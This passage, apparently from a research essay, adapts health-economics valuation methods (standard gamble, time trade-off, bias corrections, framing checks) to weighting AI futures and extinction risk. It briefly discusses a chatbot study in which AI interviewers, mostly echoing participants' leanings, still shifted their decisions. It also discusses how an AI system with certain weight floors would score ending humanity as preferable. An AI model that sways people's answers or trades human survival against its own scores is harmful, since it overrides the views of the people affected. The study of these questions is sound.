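Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, would go further and set the floor at 0 in decisions about life-extending treatment. If a patient's state has a weight of −0.1, ten extra years of life count as a loss of one QALY, and a health service could refuse a free treatment that the patient wants. Schneider argues that the public has no right to decide that someone else's life is not worth living. The same concern applies to an AI system that gives an oppressive future a negative weight. It would score ending humanity as better than letting that future continue, even if the people living in it wanted to go on.

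But a floor can also lead an AI system to take risks that people would reject. A person with a weight of −9 would prefer extinction to a more than 10% chance of permanent oppression. With the floor at −1, a system acting for this person would accept a 40% chance, because $0.6 \cdot 1 + 0.4 \cdot (-1) = 0.2$, which is better than extinction at 0. With the floor at 0, it would accept almost any chance. A separate rule against causing extinction would address Schneider's concern without limiting the negative weights, which measure how much risk of oppression people would accept.

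Health economists can accept a floor of −1 partly because few treatments involve states that bad. With AI, however, the choice of the best plan may depend on futures that fall below the floor. Researchers would therefore do better to ask the reversed gamble, keep each person's own $p$, and apply any floor only when averaging. They could then publish the scores with several floors, so that a government could see whether its preferred plan depends on which floor is used.

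## Known biases in the answers and how they are corrected

The standard gamble usually gives a state of health a higher weight than the time trade-off does, although the two are supposed to measure the same thing. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, put both questions to students in Rotterdam. For one state, 21211 (slight problems with walking and with usual activities), the mean weight was 0.750 from the gamble and 0.665 from the time trade-off. Curing someone of this state for ten years would therefore gain 2.5 QALYs on the first weight and 3.35 on the second, about a third more.

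The gap is often smaller than that. It averaged 0.03 in *A comparison of individual and collective decision making*, where it grew with the severity of the state and didn't shrink when people had practice or decided in groups. *Do we agree on health state outcomes?* (Balázs and Brodszky, 2026) reviewed studies that mostly asked patients about their own health. The gamble gave the higher weight in five of six comparisons, but never by more than 0.06. Even perfect agreement between the methods would not prove that the weights are right, since the same error could affect both.

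### Bleichrodt's explanation

Economists used to attribute the whole gap to the time trade-off and treat the gamble's weight as correct. If people value later years less, the usual formula gives a weight that is too low, as with the person whose 7 years out of 10 gave 0.7 instead of 0.73. Economists call this curvature, because a graph of value against years bends. It does not affect the gamble, where ill health and full health last equally long.

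Bleichrodt (2002), in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities*, pointed out that curvature can't explain why time trade-off weights had fitted people's other preferences about health better than gamble weights in several studies. The gamble makes no assumption about how people value years, so it should never do worse if curvature is the only bias. Bleichrodt therefore added three more biases to the explanation.

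Probability weighting means treating probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. People typically overrate probabilities below roughly 0.35 and underrate those above it. Suppose someone is indifferent between living in a health state and taking a gamble with a 70% chance of full health, but treats 70% as if it were 55%. The state is worth 0.55 to them, but its recorded value is 0.70. Most standard gamble answers are well above 0.35, so the values usually come out too high. For a very bad state with an answer below 0.35, the value would come out too low. This bias can't affect the time trade-off, which involves no probabilities.

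Loss aversion means that losses from a reference point matter more to people than gains of the same size. Bleichrodt assumes that people take the ill-health option as their reference point in both methods. In the standard gamble, they may gain full health or lose their life, so loss aversion makes them demand a higher chance of success. In the time trade-off, they gain health but lose years, so loss aversion makes them give up fewer years, and the weight for the ill-health state comes out too high in both methods.

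Interviewers can reverse the time trade-off by fixing the years in full health and asking how many years of illness would be as good. Health is then the loss and years the gain, so loss aversion should make the weight too low. Attema and colleagues' review did report low weights for this version. But in *The way that you do it?* (Attema and Brouwer, 2012), people reached their answers through a series of choices, and the difference between the two versions disappeared except for the shortest period. Loss aversion in a time trade-off may therefore depend on how the interviewer looks for the indifference point.

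Scale compatibility is the tendency to give more importance to whichever attribute the answer is expressed in. People answer a time trade-off in years, so they become more reluctant to give up years, which raises the resulting weight. They answer a gamble in probabilities, but the question contains several. People who focus on the chance of death will demand better odds, while those who focus on the chance of full health will accept worse ones. Bleichrodt therefore makes no prediction about the direction of the bias in the gamble.

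| Bias | Standard gamble weight | Time trade-off weight |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature (later years count for less) | No effect | Too low |
| Probability weighting | Usually too high | No effect |
| Loss aversion | Too high | Too high |
| Scale compatibility | Could go either way | Too high |

Nearly all the biases in the standard gamble raise its weights, while the time trade-off has one bias that lowers its weights and two that raise them. The time trade-off's biases may partly cancel, which would explain why its weights fit people's preferences better. Bleichrodt mentions an earlier study in which the fit was best when the researchers assumed no discounting.

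Correcting time trade-offs for discounting alone may therefore move the weight further from the truth, because it removes the bias that lowers the weight but leaves the other biases in place.

### The correction formula

In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) used prospect theory to work out how to correct answers to a standard gamble. The theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes how people make risky choices and includes both loss aversion and probability weighting.

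Let $U$ be the true weight of a state. Someone who takes the state as their reference point would gain $1-U$ if the gamble succeeded and lose $U$ if they died. If losses count $k$ times as much as gains, the person is indifferent when

$$w^+(p)\,(1-U) = k\,w^-(1-p)\,U$$

Here $w^+$ and $w^-$ convert a stated probability into the probability the person acts on, with separate functions for gains and losses. Solving for $U$ gives

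$$U = \frac{w^+(p)}{w^+(p) + k\,w^-(1-p)}$$

If $k$ is 1 and people take probabilities at face value, this reduces to the usual $U = p$.

The same reasoning works for a time trade-off. A person who accepts $x$ years in full health instead of ten in the state gains $(1-U)\,x$ and loses $U\,(10-x)$, if every year counts equally. At indifference the gain equals $k$ times the loss, so

$$U = \frac{x}{x + k\,(10-x)}$$

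If the loss-aversion factor is $k=2$, a time trade-off answer of 7 years out of 10 gives a corrected value of 0.54 instead of 0.70. A 70% answer to a standard gamble gives the same corrected value if we ignore probability weighting. Loss aversion of the same strength therefore distorts both methods equally, so it cannot create a gap between their uncorrected values, and both may be too high even when they agree. Correcting the 7-year answer for 3% discounting as well as loss aversion gives 0.58.

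To use the formulas, researchers need a value of $k$ for each respondent. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade-off*, get it from three questions about changes to an expected lifespan. In their example, a person is indifferent between no change and an even chance of gaining 5 years or losing 3. The same person finds an even chance of gaining 5 years or nothing as good as a sure gain of 2 years, and an even chance of losing 3 years or nothing as bad as a sure loss of 1 year. The chances of gaining 5 years and losing 3 cancel out in the first answer, so losing 1 year matters as much as gaining 2, and $k$ is 2.

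### What the corrections do to health weights

The 2019 study was the first to correct both methods for loss aversion, probability weighting and curvature at once. Its 99 students imagined having lived in perfect health until 50 and then catching a disease, with 20 years left to live. Two refused to give up any time, which left 97 for the analysis. Their median $k$ was 2, and the middle half ranged from 1.00 to 3.52.

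| State | Time trade-off, raw | Standard gamble, raw | Time trade-off, corrected | Standard gamble, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21211 | 0.665 | 0.750 | 0.492 | 0.506 |
| 31221 | 0.605 | 0.706 | 0.442 | 0.456 |
| 32341 | 0.390 | 0.518 | 0.279 | 0.319 |

After correction, the differences between the methods were no longer statistically significant. That is good evidence for most of Bleichrodt's explanation, though one of its predictions failed. Correcting the time trade-off for curvature alone should have raised the weight of 21211, but it lowered it from 0.665 to 0.611. Lipman and colleagues suspect this is because of how their students valued lost years.

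The correction's success also depended on how the researchers estimated each student's probability weighting. They first drew straight lines between the measured points. When they used a standard curve instead, the corrected weights for 21211 were 0.496 from the time trade-off and 0.598 from the gamble, a larger gap than before any correction.

In *Health Utility Bias*, Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin (2008) tested the idea that the time trade-off's biases cancel. They combined 27 studies that had also used a rating scale, on which people give each state a number. Ratings depend heavily on context. In one experiment, people asked to rate the size of the number 9 rated it larger than other people rated 221, presumably because they compared 9 with other single digits. But such errors vary from study to study, so they should average out, while a consistent bias in one of the other methods should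 remain.

On average, the time trade-off matched the ratings. The gamble gave higher weights, but the difference disappeared when Doctor and colleagues corrected the gamble for loss aversion and probability weighting. This suggests raw time trade-off weights are about right, assuming rating scales have no consistent bias of their own. The researchers could not rule out such a bias.

Both studies imply that raw gamble weights are too high, but they differ on how far to lower them. If the time trade-off's biases cancelled out, the corrected weight for 21211 should have stayed near 0.665, but it fell to about 0.5.

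### Asking people which weight is right

Another check is to show respondents their own results. In a study from his thesis, *Decisions About Health*, Lipman (2020) had 119 students value five health states by both methods. For each state, a computer then marked the student's two weights on a scale, in random order and without naming the methods, and the student picked the one that better represented the state's value. Students picked the time trade-off weight in 349 of 595 cases.

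The students may have been choosing the lower number rather than the time trade-off itself. When the gamble had given the higher weight, they picked the time trade-off in 247 of 351 cases. When the time trade-off had given the higher weight, they picked the gamble in 115 of 183. Those who then adjusted the number they had picked also lowered it more often than they raised it. These results fit the view that both methods give weights that are too high. However, marking a point on a scale is much like using a rating scale, which often gives low values, and only 13% of the students ranked the five states consistently throughout.

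The 2022 study applied the corrections to composite time trade-off answers from 150 members of the Dutch public. Their median $k$ was again about 2. The mean weight of 11211, the state with slight problems in usual activities, fell only from 0.96 to 0.93. For 55555, the worst state, the mean fell from −0.68 to either −0.94 or −3.41.

The two results for 55555 assume different reference points in the lead-time question. If people's reference point is the full twenty years, ten healthy and ten in the state, loss aversion applies equally to everything they give up and cancels out. If their reference point is ten healthy years, each healthy year they give up counts $k$ times, which makes the state look that much worse. Lipman and colleagues had no evidence about which assumption was right.

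These respondents could also adjust their own weights afterwards. For state 13313, their adjustments lowered the mean from 0.80 to 0.76, while the formulas lowered it to 0.70 or 0.67. The formulas may overcorrect, or respondents may have stayed too close to the number on the screen.

### Corrected weights for AI futures

An AI study based on standard gambles would rely on the method whose raw weights look most inflated. To see how much a correction could matter, we can apply the 2019 medians to gambles between extinction and the best future. The standard curve for probability weighting is

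$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

The median $\gamma$ was 0.92 for gains and 0.84 for losses. A value of 1 would mean no distortion.

| Highest extinction risk accepted | Raw weight | Corrected for loss aversion ($k=2$) | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.858 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.818 | 0.766 |
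| 20% | 0.80 | 0.667 | 0.625 |

The full correction lowers a raw weight of 0.90 to about 0.77. For a 1% answer, it lowers the weight from 0.99 to 0.96, which puts the future four times as far below the best one as the raw weight did. The correction is proportionally larger at low risks because people overrate those the most.

The correction therefore also changes how futures compare with each other. For the person from the earlier sections, company control of the government (0.80) was four times as far below the best future as F (0.95), but after the full correction it is less than three times as far below.

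The older parameters that Doctor and colleagues used, which come from experiments about money, change the weights even more. They lower 0.90 to 0.65 and 0.99 to 0.91. For a person who accepts a 1% risk, switching between two published sets of parameters changes the weight by 0.05, which is five times the loss of 0.01 that the raw answer implied.

Neither set is reliable for risks this small. The 2019 study measured probability weighting only between 10% and 90%, so the results for 1% and 5% assume the curve keeps the same shape below 10%, where most answers about extinction may well fall.

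A correction can also reverse a decision. In the earlier choice between two plans, plan X (97% future A, 3% extinction) beat plan Y (90% best future, 10% extinction) when A had a weight of 0.95. Correcting only for loss aversion, with $k=2$, lowers A to 0.905 and gives

$$\text{Plan X: } 0.97 \cdot 0.905 \approx 0.88 \qquad \text{Plan Y: } 0.90$$

Plan Y is now better, although the respondent's answer is the same. If we correct only for probability weighting, the plans score almost the same, at 0.896 for X and 0.900 for Y.

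If we correct only for loss aversion, the ranking changes once $k$ passes about 1.5. In the 2019 study, 28% of the students had a $k$ of 1 or less, and for people like them plan X would stay ahead. Applying the median $k$ to everyone would give the wrong ranking for these people, so a study would need to measure $k$ for each respondent.

Corrections do little, however, about people who refuse almost any risk. The full correction lowers a raw weight of 0.999999 only to about 0.99998.

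### Doubts about the level and the reference point

The corrected health weights lie even further from national values than the raw ones. In the Dutch value set, health state 21211 (slight problems in walking and usual activities) has a weight of 0.876. The students' raw time trade-off weight was 0.665, and correction lowered it to 0.492. At that weight, twenty years in this state would be worth less than ten years in full health, which is hard to believe.

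This objection is weaker than it looks because the Dutch values come from uncorrected time trade-offs, so they are also too high if loss aversion inflates such answers. The students' raw weights were also unusually low, perhaps because the students were young or because of how the researchers framed the questions. The mild state in the 2022 study ended up at a believable 0.93. Even so, a correction that makes two methods agree does not show that their shared value is right.

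The formula's assumption that respondents take the certain option as their reference point seems a more serious problem for AI futures. A patient offered surgery may well do this, since they already have the illness. But a respondent asked about company control of the government doesn't live under it, and may compare every outcome with the present instead.

Suppose a person's true weights are 0.90 for the present and 0.80 for company control, with $k=2$ and no probability weighting. If they start from the present, company control is a loss of 0.10, extinction is a loss of 0.90 and the best future is a gain of 0.10. They are indifferent when

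$$-2 \cdot 0.10 = p \cdot 0.10 - 2\,(1-p) \cdot 0.90$$

which gives $p \approx 0.84$. The raw weight is therefore only slightly too high. The formula, which wrongly treats company control as the reference point, would turn 0.84 into 0.73, so the corrected weight would be further from 0.80 than the raw one.

The reference point matters just as much for futures worse than extinction. In the reversed gamble, extinction is the certain option. If respondents take it as their reference point, the best future is a gain and permanent oppression is a loss, and correcting for $k=2$ halves the weight of oppression from −9 to −4.5. This makes oppression look less bad, whereas correction in the 2022 study made the worst health states look worse. But few people are likely to use extinction as their reference point. If respondents use the present instead, both extinction and oppression are losses, and halving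 the weight would be a mistake.

Interviewers might reduce the problem by making both options risky, because people seem to follow expected utility more closely when neither option is certain. They could ask everyone the version suggested earlier for people who refuse any risk, in which both options carry a 1% risk of extinction. Comparing the answers with those to the ordinary gamble would show how much difference the certain option makes.

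### Whether loss aversion about extinction is an error

Bleichrodt treats people's departures from expected utility as biases that should not influence decisions about which programmes to fund. The best argument for this is that loss aversion makes people's answers depend on their starting point. Suppose someone has a loss aversion of $k=2$ and a true weight of 0.905 for future A. If they start from A, they accept up to a 5% risk of extinction to get the best future. But if the launch of an AI system is already planned, they may have come to see the best future as their starting point. Both A and extinction are then losses, so $k$ cancels out, and they would accept up to a 9.5% risk of extinction rather than cancel the launch. The futures are the same in both cases, so it is hard to defend both answers.

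The 2019 study uses "bias" only for a departure from the standard model and does not call loss aversion irrational. A person could believe, after careful thought, that destroying a decent world is much worse than failing to reach a better one. Expected utility can represent that belief by placing A much closer to the best future than to extinction. The raw weight of 0.95 would then be accurate, and correcting it would remove part of what the person values.

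A $k$ measured with questions about one's own lifespan can't separate these explanations. The extra caution people showed for society in Cooper and colleagues' study might be stronger loss aversion or a principle about risking other people's lives. Probability weighting is easier to call an error, since few people would insist that a 1% risk should count as 2%.

Bleichrodt and colleagues propose using corrected weights when researchers cannot work through the biases with respondents directly. In a survey on AI futures, interviewers could at least try to work through them. The interviewer could tell a respondent that their answer favours plan X, explain that people often give losses extra weight, and ask whether they would still choose X over Y. If they would, there is little reason to adjust their answer with a formula.

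Whether to correct for caution also depends on which mistake would be worse. If the caution is a bias and researchers leave it in, an AI system may pass up a better future that the person would have wanted. If researchers remove caution that is a considered view, the system would treat someone who accepted a 5% risk of extinction as accepting 9.5%, or 14% with both corrections. The second mistake could be permanent, so it seems safer to base decisions on the raw weights and publish the corrected ones beside them to show which decisions depend on the correction.

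## Checking answers for framing effects and inconsistency

Correcting an answer for loss aversion makes sense only if there is a stable preference behind it. People often answer questions they have never considered, and their answers may come from the first number they saw or how the interviewer phrased the choice. Researchers can test for this by randomly varying these features between respondents and checking whether the average answer changes. They can also ask the same respondent several related questions and check whether the answers are consistent.

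### The opening offer and the search routine

Every search for an indifference point has to start from some offer, and that offer can bias the answer. Ternent and Tsuchiya (2012), in *A note on the expected biases in conventional iterative health state valuation protocols*, take this concern from surveys that ask what people would pay for something. People who are unsure what a thing is worth tend to treat the first price as a clue, so their final answer stays close to it. If every time trade-off started at a weight of 0.5, states worth more than that would be valued too low and states worth less would be valued too high.

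*Influenced from the start* (Augestad, Stavem and colleagues, 2016) reports an online experiment in Norway that tested whether the opening offer affects people's answers. The researchers asked 484 people to value eight health states and randomly gave each person one of 11 opening offers, equivalent to weights from 0 to 1. The average weight was 0.37 higher with the highest opening offer than with the lowest. The gap was still 0.19 after the researchers excluded people whose answers made little sense, such as those who rated the best state below the worst. The order of the states and the distances between them hardly changed, so a person's answers can be consistent with each other even when an arbitrary first offer has shifted them all up or down.

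In a second experiment, some respondents first compared ten years in the state with immediate death, and others first compared it with five years in full health. The same exclusion rules removed 33% of the first group and 9% of the second. The interview itself therefore partly causes nonsensical answers, and excluding the people who give them does not remove the problem.

Suppose one interviewer asking about AI futures opens with a 50% risk of extinction and another opens with 1%, which imply weights of 0.50 and 0.99. For the mildest state in the Norwegian survey, raising the opening offer by 0.1 raised the weight by about 0.014. If gambles behave the same way, the two interviewers' weights would differ by about 0.07. The same public could then appear to accept, for example, a 12% risk of extinction with the first interviewer and a 5% risk with the second. Cooper and colleagues opened at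 50% and only moved down, so any such effect would have made their respondents look more willing to take risks.

The sequence of questions after the first offer can also affect answers. In the routine that Ternent and Tsuchiya examine, a person needs three questions to reach a weight of 0.4 and five to reach 0.375. Attema and colleagues warn that respondents may notice which answers end the search and choose them to finish sooner. Bisection avoids this because everyone answers the same number of questions.

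Respondents may also have a motive to misstate their limit. Ternent and Tsuchiya suggest that people might exaggerate how bad an illness is if they think doing so would benefit patients. Similarly, someone who wants stricter rules for AI has a reason to understate the extinction risk they would accept.

Randomising the opening offer shows how strongly it affects answers, but doesn't reveal the right weight, because no opening offer is the correct one. In *An exploration of the non‐iterative time trade‐off method to value health states*, Feng, Hole and colleagues (2018) instead dropped the search and gave people a series of separate choices in which no offer depended on the previous answer. The drawback is that researchers need a statistical model to turn the choices into weights.

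### Displays and wording

Dolan and colleagues compared boards with booklets for both the standard gamble and the time trade-off, making four versions in all. *Mapping visual analogue scale health state valuations onto standard gamble and time trade-off values* reports on a study with the same four versions. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, switching between boards and booklets made more difference than switching between the two methods. If a survey used boards for one method and a booklet for the other, researchers could mistake an effect of the display for a difference between the methods.

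The range of answers on a display can also affect which one people choose. Ternent and Tsuchiya describe an experiment in which people picked the most they would pay from a printed list of amounts. The average was 30% higher when the list went up to £1,000 than when it stopped at £100. A survey on AI futures needs fine steps at low risks, but a list that runs only from 0% to 10% may suggest that every sensible answer is in that range. Researchers could show a random part of the sample a list with a higher maximum to see whether answers rise.

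Wording can also have a large effect. In *Influence of elicitation procedure and phrasing on health state valuations* (2019), Hao, Heintz and colleagues interviewed patients with type 2 diabetes in Nanjing about their own health. In one question, the researchers first told patients that they had ten years left to live and asked about "giving up" some of them for full health. Some patients objected, and the average weight was 0.87. The researchers then removed both phrases and described a choice between two lives. A further 33 patients gave an average of 0.74, so the loss from full health doubled from 0.13 to 0.26. The new version also had a different layout, and these patients joined the study later, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

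An interviewer could describe the same gamble as a 5% risk that humanity dies out or as a 95% chance that it survives and reaches the best future. Researchers could test for a framing effect by giving each description to a random half of the sample. If people accept more risk under the second description, some of their caution comes from the phrasing.

### What people look at, and round numbers

Lipman and Pachur, in *Decision processes underlying health state valuation*, recorded which parts of a question people read. They showed each choice to 167 people in the UK as a set of closed boxes, which they had to click to see a duration, a health state or a probability. In the time trade-off, people divided their attention almost evenly between durations and health states. In the standard gamble, they spent less time on durations than on health states and probabilities, which is sensible because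 every outcome except immediate death lasted ten years.

People who looked longer at durations gave higher weights in the time trade-off, and those who looked longer at probabilities gave higher weights in the gamble. This fits scale compatibility, but the correlations were only 0.14 and 0.08, so attention explains very little of the variation in weights.

Closed boxes might be more useful for AI futures, because each card has several unfamiliar lines. A respondent who never opens the box for human control can't have taken it into account, even if their answers are consistent.

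Many answers are also rounded guesses. In *Valuing health-related quality of life*, answers from the English public bunched at weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. Rounding could matter more with AI because the acceptable risks are small. Someone whose real limit is a 7% risk of extinction will probably say 5% or 10%. In the earlier choice between plans X and Y, the ranking changed at about 7.2%, so rounding up to 10% would reverse this person's ranking of the plans. The extra 7% step suggested earlier would help to prevent this.

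### Testing a single respondent

The simplest test is to repeat a question, as Abdel Haq and colleagues did with their life stories. A person at their indifference point has no reason to pick the same option twice, so a changed answer may not be a sign of carelessness. Interviewers should also repeat some offers that are far from the indifference point. Someone who would accept a risk of at most 5% may waver at 5%, but they should not refuse a risk of 0.1% or accept one of 50%.

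A dominance test uses two states where one is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. In *Logical inconsistencies in time trade-off valuation of EQ-5D-5L health states*, Yang, van Busschbach and colleagues (2017) count an answer as inconsistent if a respondent gives the worse state a higher value. They studied 1,296 people in five Chinese cities and looked for causes of inconsistency in the respondents, the interviewers and the interview process.

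Researchers can also include a question with only one sensible answer. Lipman and Pachur asked people to choose between ten years with diabetes and eleven years in full health, and excluded seven people who failed checks of this kind. *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* describes a survey that asked whether 100 people should each get one extra year of life or ten. If someone chose one year, the survey paused so that they could reconsider or leave.

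Dominance tests are harder to apply to AI futures because people may disagree about how to rank some levels, such as those for human control. The survival dimension suits these tests better, since almost everyone would rather have AI disasters kill one person in a thousand than one in ten. For the other dimensions, researchers could check each respondent's answers against their own ranking of the levels.

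Another approach is to let people review their own answers. In *Valuation of the EQ-5D-5L with composite time trade-off for the German population*, 100 respondents valued ten health states each, saw the ranking that their answers implied, and could remove any answer they thought was wrong. Forty people removed at least one, but they removed only 67 of the 1,000 answers. They most often removed their answer for 55555, the worst state. If the same happened with AI futures, the survey would lose information about the outcomes that matter most.

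In *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities* (2004), van Osch, Wakker and colleagues let people change earlier answers instead, which keeps those people in the data. After each search they also asked whether the two options were equally good. They still excluded two of their 45 respondents because of problems with a related set of gambles on length of life. One had objected, "God decides what will happen, not I." This person may well have understood the question and rejected its premise, in which case asking it again would not have helped. Some people may feel the same way about gambling with the survival of humanity.

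### Tests with questions about AI

Two US surveys by the research organisation Rethink Priorities suggest that the answer format can greatly affect the results. In the first, from April 2023, an estimated 66% of US adults thought it "not at all likely" that AI would cause human extinction. In June the organisation asked 2,407 people for a percentage instead. The estimated median was 15% and the mean was 26%, although the most common answer was about 1%.

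Only about half of the public would give extinction a 15% chance or less. If opinions stayed the same between the two surveys, some people who would call extinction "not at all likely" would also put its chance above 15%. Opinions could have changed between the surveys, but the public's general worry about AI barely moved.

These questions were about beliefs, but a standard gamble may also require respondents to give a percentage, which may be just as unreliable. No newer survey appears to have compared verbal and percentage scales on random halves of one sample. A valuation study could run a similar test by asking half its respondents to name a percentage and the other half to choose between fixed gambles.

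In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) gave US adults ten scenarios, each of which set two of five values (safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity) against each other. In one, a user with little savings wants help with a resignation letter after a bad day at work, and respondents decided whether the AI should write it at once or first talk through the consequences. Respondents saw every scenario twice, with the order of the options reversed the second time. The 1,649 people in the analysis made the same choice both times for about 79% of the scenarios.

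Mitic and colleagues interpret the other 21% as near-indifference because people were slower when they contradicted themselves. On average, the same person took 9 seconds longer on scenarios where they switched than on those where they didn't, and scenarios with more switching also had longer typical response times. Careless people would presumably have answered quickly, but people who found a scenario confusing might also have been slow, so the timing is stronger evidence against carelessness than against confusion.

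The 79% figure should be compared with chance, since a person who guessed every time would agree with themselves half the time. If people had firm preferences in 59% of cases and guessed in the other 41%, they would agree with themselves about 79% of the time.

Even the consistent choices did not form a fixed ranking of values. When a person chose consistently on all three pairs among three values, the choices formed a loop 19.4% of the time, such as safety over honesty, honesty over autonomy, and autonomy over safety. Random choices would form loops 25% of the time. Each pair of values had its own scenario, so the loops may only mean that the importance of safety depends on the situation. This is a reason to ask people about whole futures instead of how much they value safety in general.

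### If an AI runs the interview

Using an AI interviewer would make a large survey cheaper, and Anthropic has already used Claude to interview tens of thousands of people. But the conversation could change people's answers. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this on 1,510 Americans in March 2026. Participants said which way they were leaning on each of ten decisions, then talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before making some of them.

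The chatbot mostly raised arguments for the side the participant already favoured. Even so, the chats brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between them without a chat. The effect was not significantly different for decisions involving risk, which included a small standard gamble. In it, people stated what chance of winning $3 would be worth as much to them as a certain $0.30.

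Some of this influence may be helpful, since the chats also made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer. A question about acceptable extinction risk has no correct answer, so researchers couldn't tell whether a chat had informed people or only swayed them. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to make participants more confident in their leaning, the two sides no longer moved significantly closer together. An AI interviewer's instructions could therefore affect the results, which is especially concerning if an AI company writes them.

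An AI that only reads out the offers would probably have less influence on people's answers than one that discusses them. A study could publish its instructions and randomly assign people to a human interviewer, a plain online form or one of several AI models. Human interviewers are not a neutral standard, because in the English survey the share of states that people rated worse than dead depended on who interviewed them.

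### Whether the size of a disaster matters

People may also react to the idea of a disaster and ignore how many people it kills. With about eight billion people alive, the second level of the survival dimension means eight million deaths and the third means 800 million. Respondents should consider the third level clearly worse, though not necessarily exactly a hundred times as bad.

No published study appears to have tested whether the death toll in a described AI future changes how much extinction risk people would accept to escape it. It would be best to show two different death tolls to separate groups, because someone who sees both will notice the difference and may feel obliged to respond to it. If both groups accept the same extinction risk, the death toll has had no effect on their answers.

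Researchers could test the probabilities in the same way, by offering one group a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction and another a 1 in 100,000 risk. If the same share of each group refuses, people may object to any added risk or have no sense of how large the risk is, and interviewers would have to ask them why they refused.

### Checks for a pilot survey

| Check | What a failure would show |
|---|---|
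| Give random groups different opening offers | The first number people see partly determines the weight |
| Describe the gamble as a risk of extinction to half the sample and as a chance of survival to the other half | Some of the caution, or some of the willingness to take risks, comes from the wording |
| Repeat an offer far from the person's indifference point | The person has no stable limit or did not understand the question |
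| Compare two futures that differ only in how many people AI disasters kill | A person who prefers the deadlier future has probably misread a card |
| Ask half the sample for a percentage and the other half for choices | The acceptable risk depends on the answer format |
| Randomly assign human interviewers, online forms and AI models | The interviewer is influencing the answers |
| Show different death tolls to separate groups | People are reacting to the idea of a disaster and ignoring its size |

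## Valuing outcomes that no respondent has lived through

A respondent can pass all those checks and still be wrong about what living in a particular future would be like. For example, someone may say in every question format that they would accept a 20% risk of extinction to escape constant monitoring by AI systems, but they might hardly notice the monitoring after living with it for a year.

Health valuation has always had this problem. Most people who value severe EQ-5D states have never been in them, and no respondent has been dead, although death sets the zero of the scale. But health economists can at least ask people who are ill to value their own health, and see how far off the public's guesses are.

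### How far healthy people miss

*Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011) combined 30 studies in which both patients and people without the illness answered valuation questions. In time trade-offs, patients' weights averaged 0.05 higher. In standard gambles, the difference was only 0.01 and not statistically significant, perhaps because risk aversion pushes both groups' answers towards the top of the scale.

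The gap between patients' and other people's weights depends heavily on what the patients are valuing. In 22 of the time trade-off comparisons, both groups valued a written description, and their weights differed by only 0.02. In the other three, patients valued their own health, and their weights were 0.24 higher than other people's, a difference of 2.4 QALYs over ten years. Three comparisons are very few. Peeters suggests that loss aversion may contribute to this larger gap, since patients already "own" the state they are valuing.

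Later studies found gaps similar in size to the overall average. In *Differences in health state valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer*, the public gave all ten states lower weights than survivors did. The adjusted gap was 0.044, or about five months of life in ten years. *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences* reports a gap of 0.069 among people with chronic low back pain. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011) argue in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?* that most such gaps probably come from the measurement methods rather than from what patients know.

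Experience doesn't always produce agreement either. *QALYs versus Experience* (Kahneman, 2008) describes a study of colostomy, an operation after which waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen. People living with a colostomy were in about as good a mood as healthy people, but people whose colostomy had been reversed remembered that time as terrible. In a time trade-off, the former patients' answers implied twice as large a loss as the current patients' answers did. Both groups had lived with the condition, so asking only people with experience doesn't settle which weight to use.

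### Adaptation and the focusing illusion

*Evaluating the "Disability Paradox" in Conjunction with Resource Allocation* (Brazier, 2005) summarises the explanations Peter Ubel and colleagues proposed for the gap between patients' ratings and the public's. A short description leaves out most of a patient's life, and healthy readers dwell on the bad parts it mentions. Illness may also change what people mean by a good or bad rating. Patients also adapt, and healthy people often fail to predict how much.

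Kahneman thinks that when healthy people put a value on blindness, they are reporting how much they fear it. The question makes them think about blindness, so they imagine a blind person who is also thinking about it, but most of the time a blind person is thinking about something else. Kahneman calls this mistake the focusing illusion. For example, Americans tend to believe that Californians are happier because of the climate, but Kahneman and a colleague found no difference in happiness. Similarly, within a month of becoming paraplegic, people are in a reasonably good mood more than half of the time.

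Chronic pain and depression are exceptions, because people keep noticing them. In *Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation*, Powell, Karimi and colleagues (2022) showed focus groups in Sheffield results that fit this. Compared with patients' reports, the public had overestimated how much physical problems affect daily life and underestimated how much mental ones do. Researchers therefore can't correct the public's weights by raising them all by the same amount.

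Patients make mistaken predictions too. In *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, people with spinal cord injuries expected their health rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, to rise by 0.16 between the first and third interviews. It rose by 0.06, which was not statistically significant.

If the focusing illusion affects how people judge AI futures, they will probably overestimate how bad it would be to live with things they could ignore most of the time. A person in a society where nobody can overrule the AI systems might spend most days thinking about work, family and dinner. Monitoring with punishment could be harder to ignore, as chronic pain is, because people would have to keep watching what they say. These are guesses, and we can't check them because no one has lived in these futures.

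### Weights from people's own health

Burström, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Swedish experience-based value sets for EQ-5D health states*, built a value set from people's answers about their own health. They used postal surveys from 2004 and 2006 in which about 45,000 people answered a ten-year time trade-off about their current health. Respondents also completed the older EQ-5D, which has three levels per dimension and 243 possible states, so the researchers could estimate how much each problem lowered the weight.

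Severe anxiety or depression lowered the QALY weight most, by 0.208. Severe mobility problems lowered it by 0.125 and severe pain by 0.090, and having any severe problem lowered it by a further 0.043. *Predictive ability of the American Society of Anaesthesiologists physical status classification system* reports weights from 0.97 for people with no problems down to 0.34 for the worst state. Curing someone of that state for ten years therefore gains about 6.3 QALYs, compared with 15.9 under the UK's 1990s value set, which is based on imagined states and rates this one as worse than being dead.

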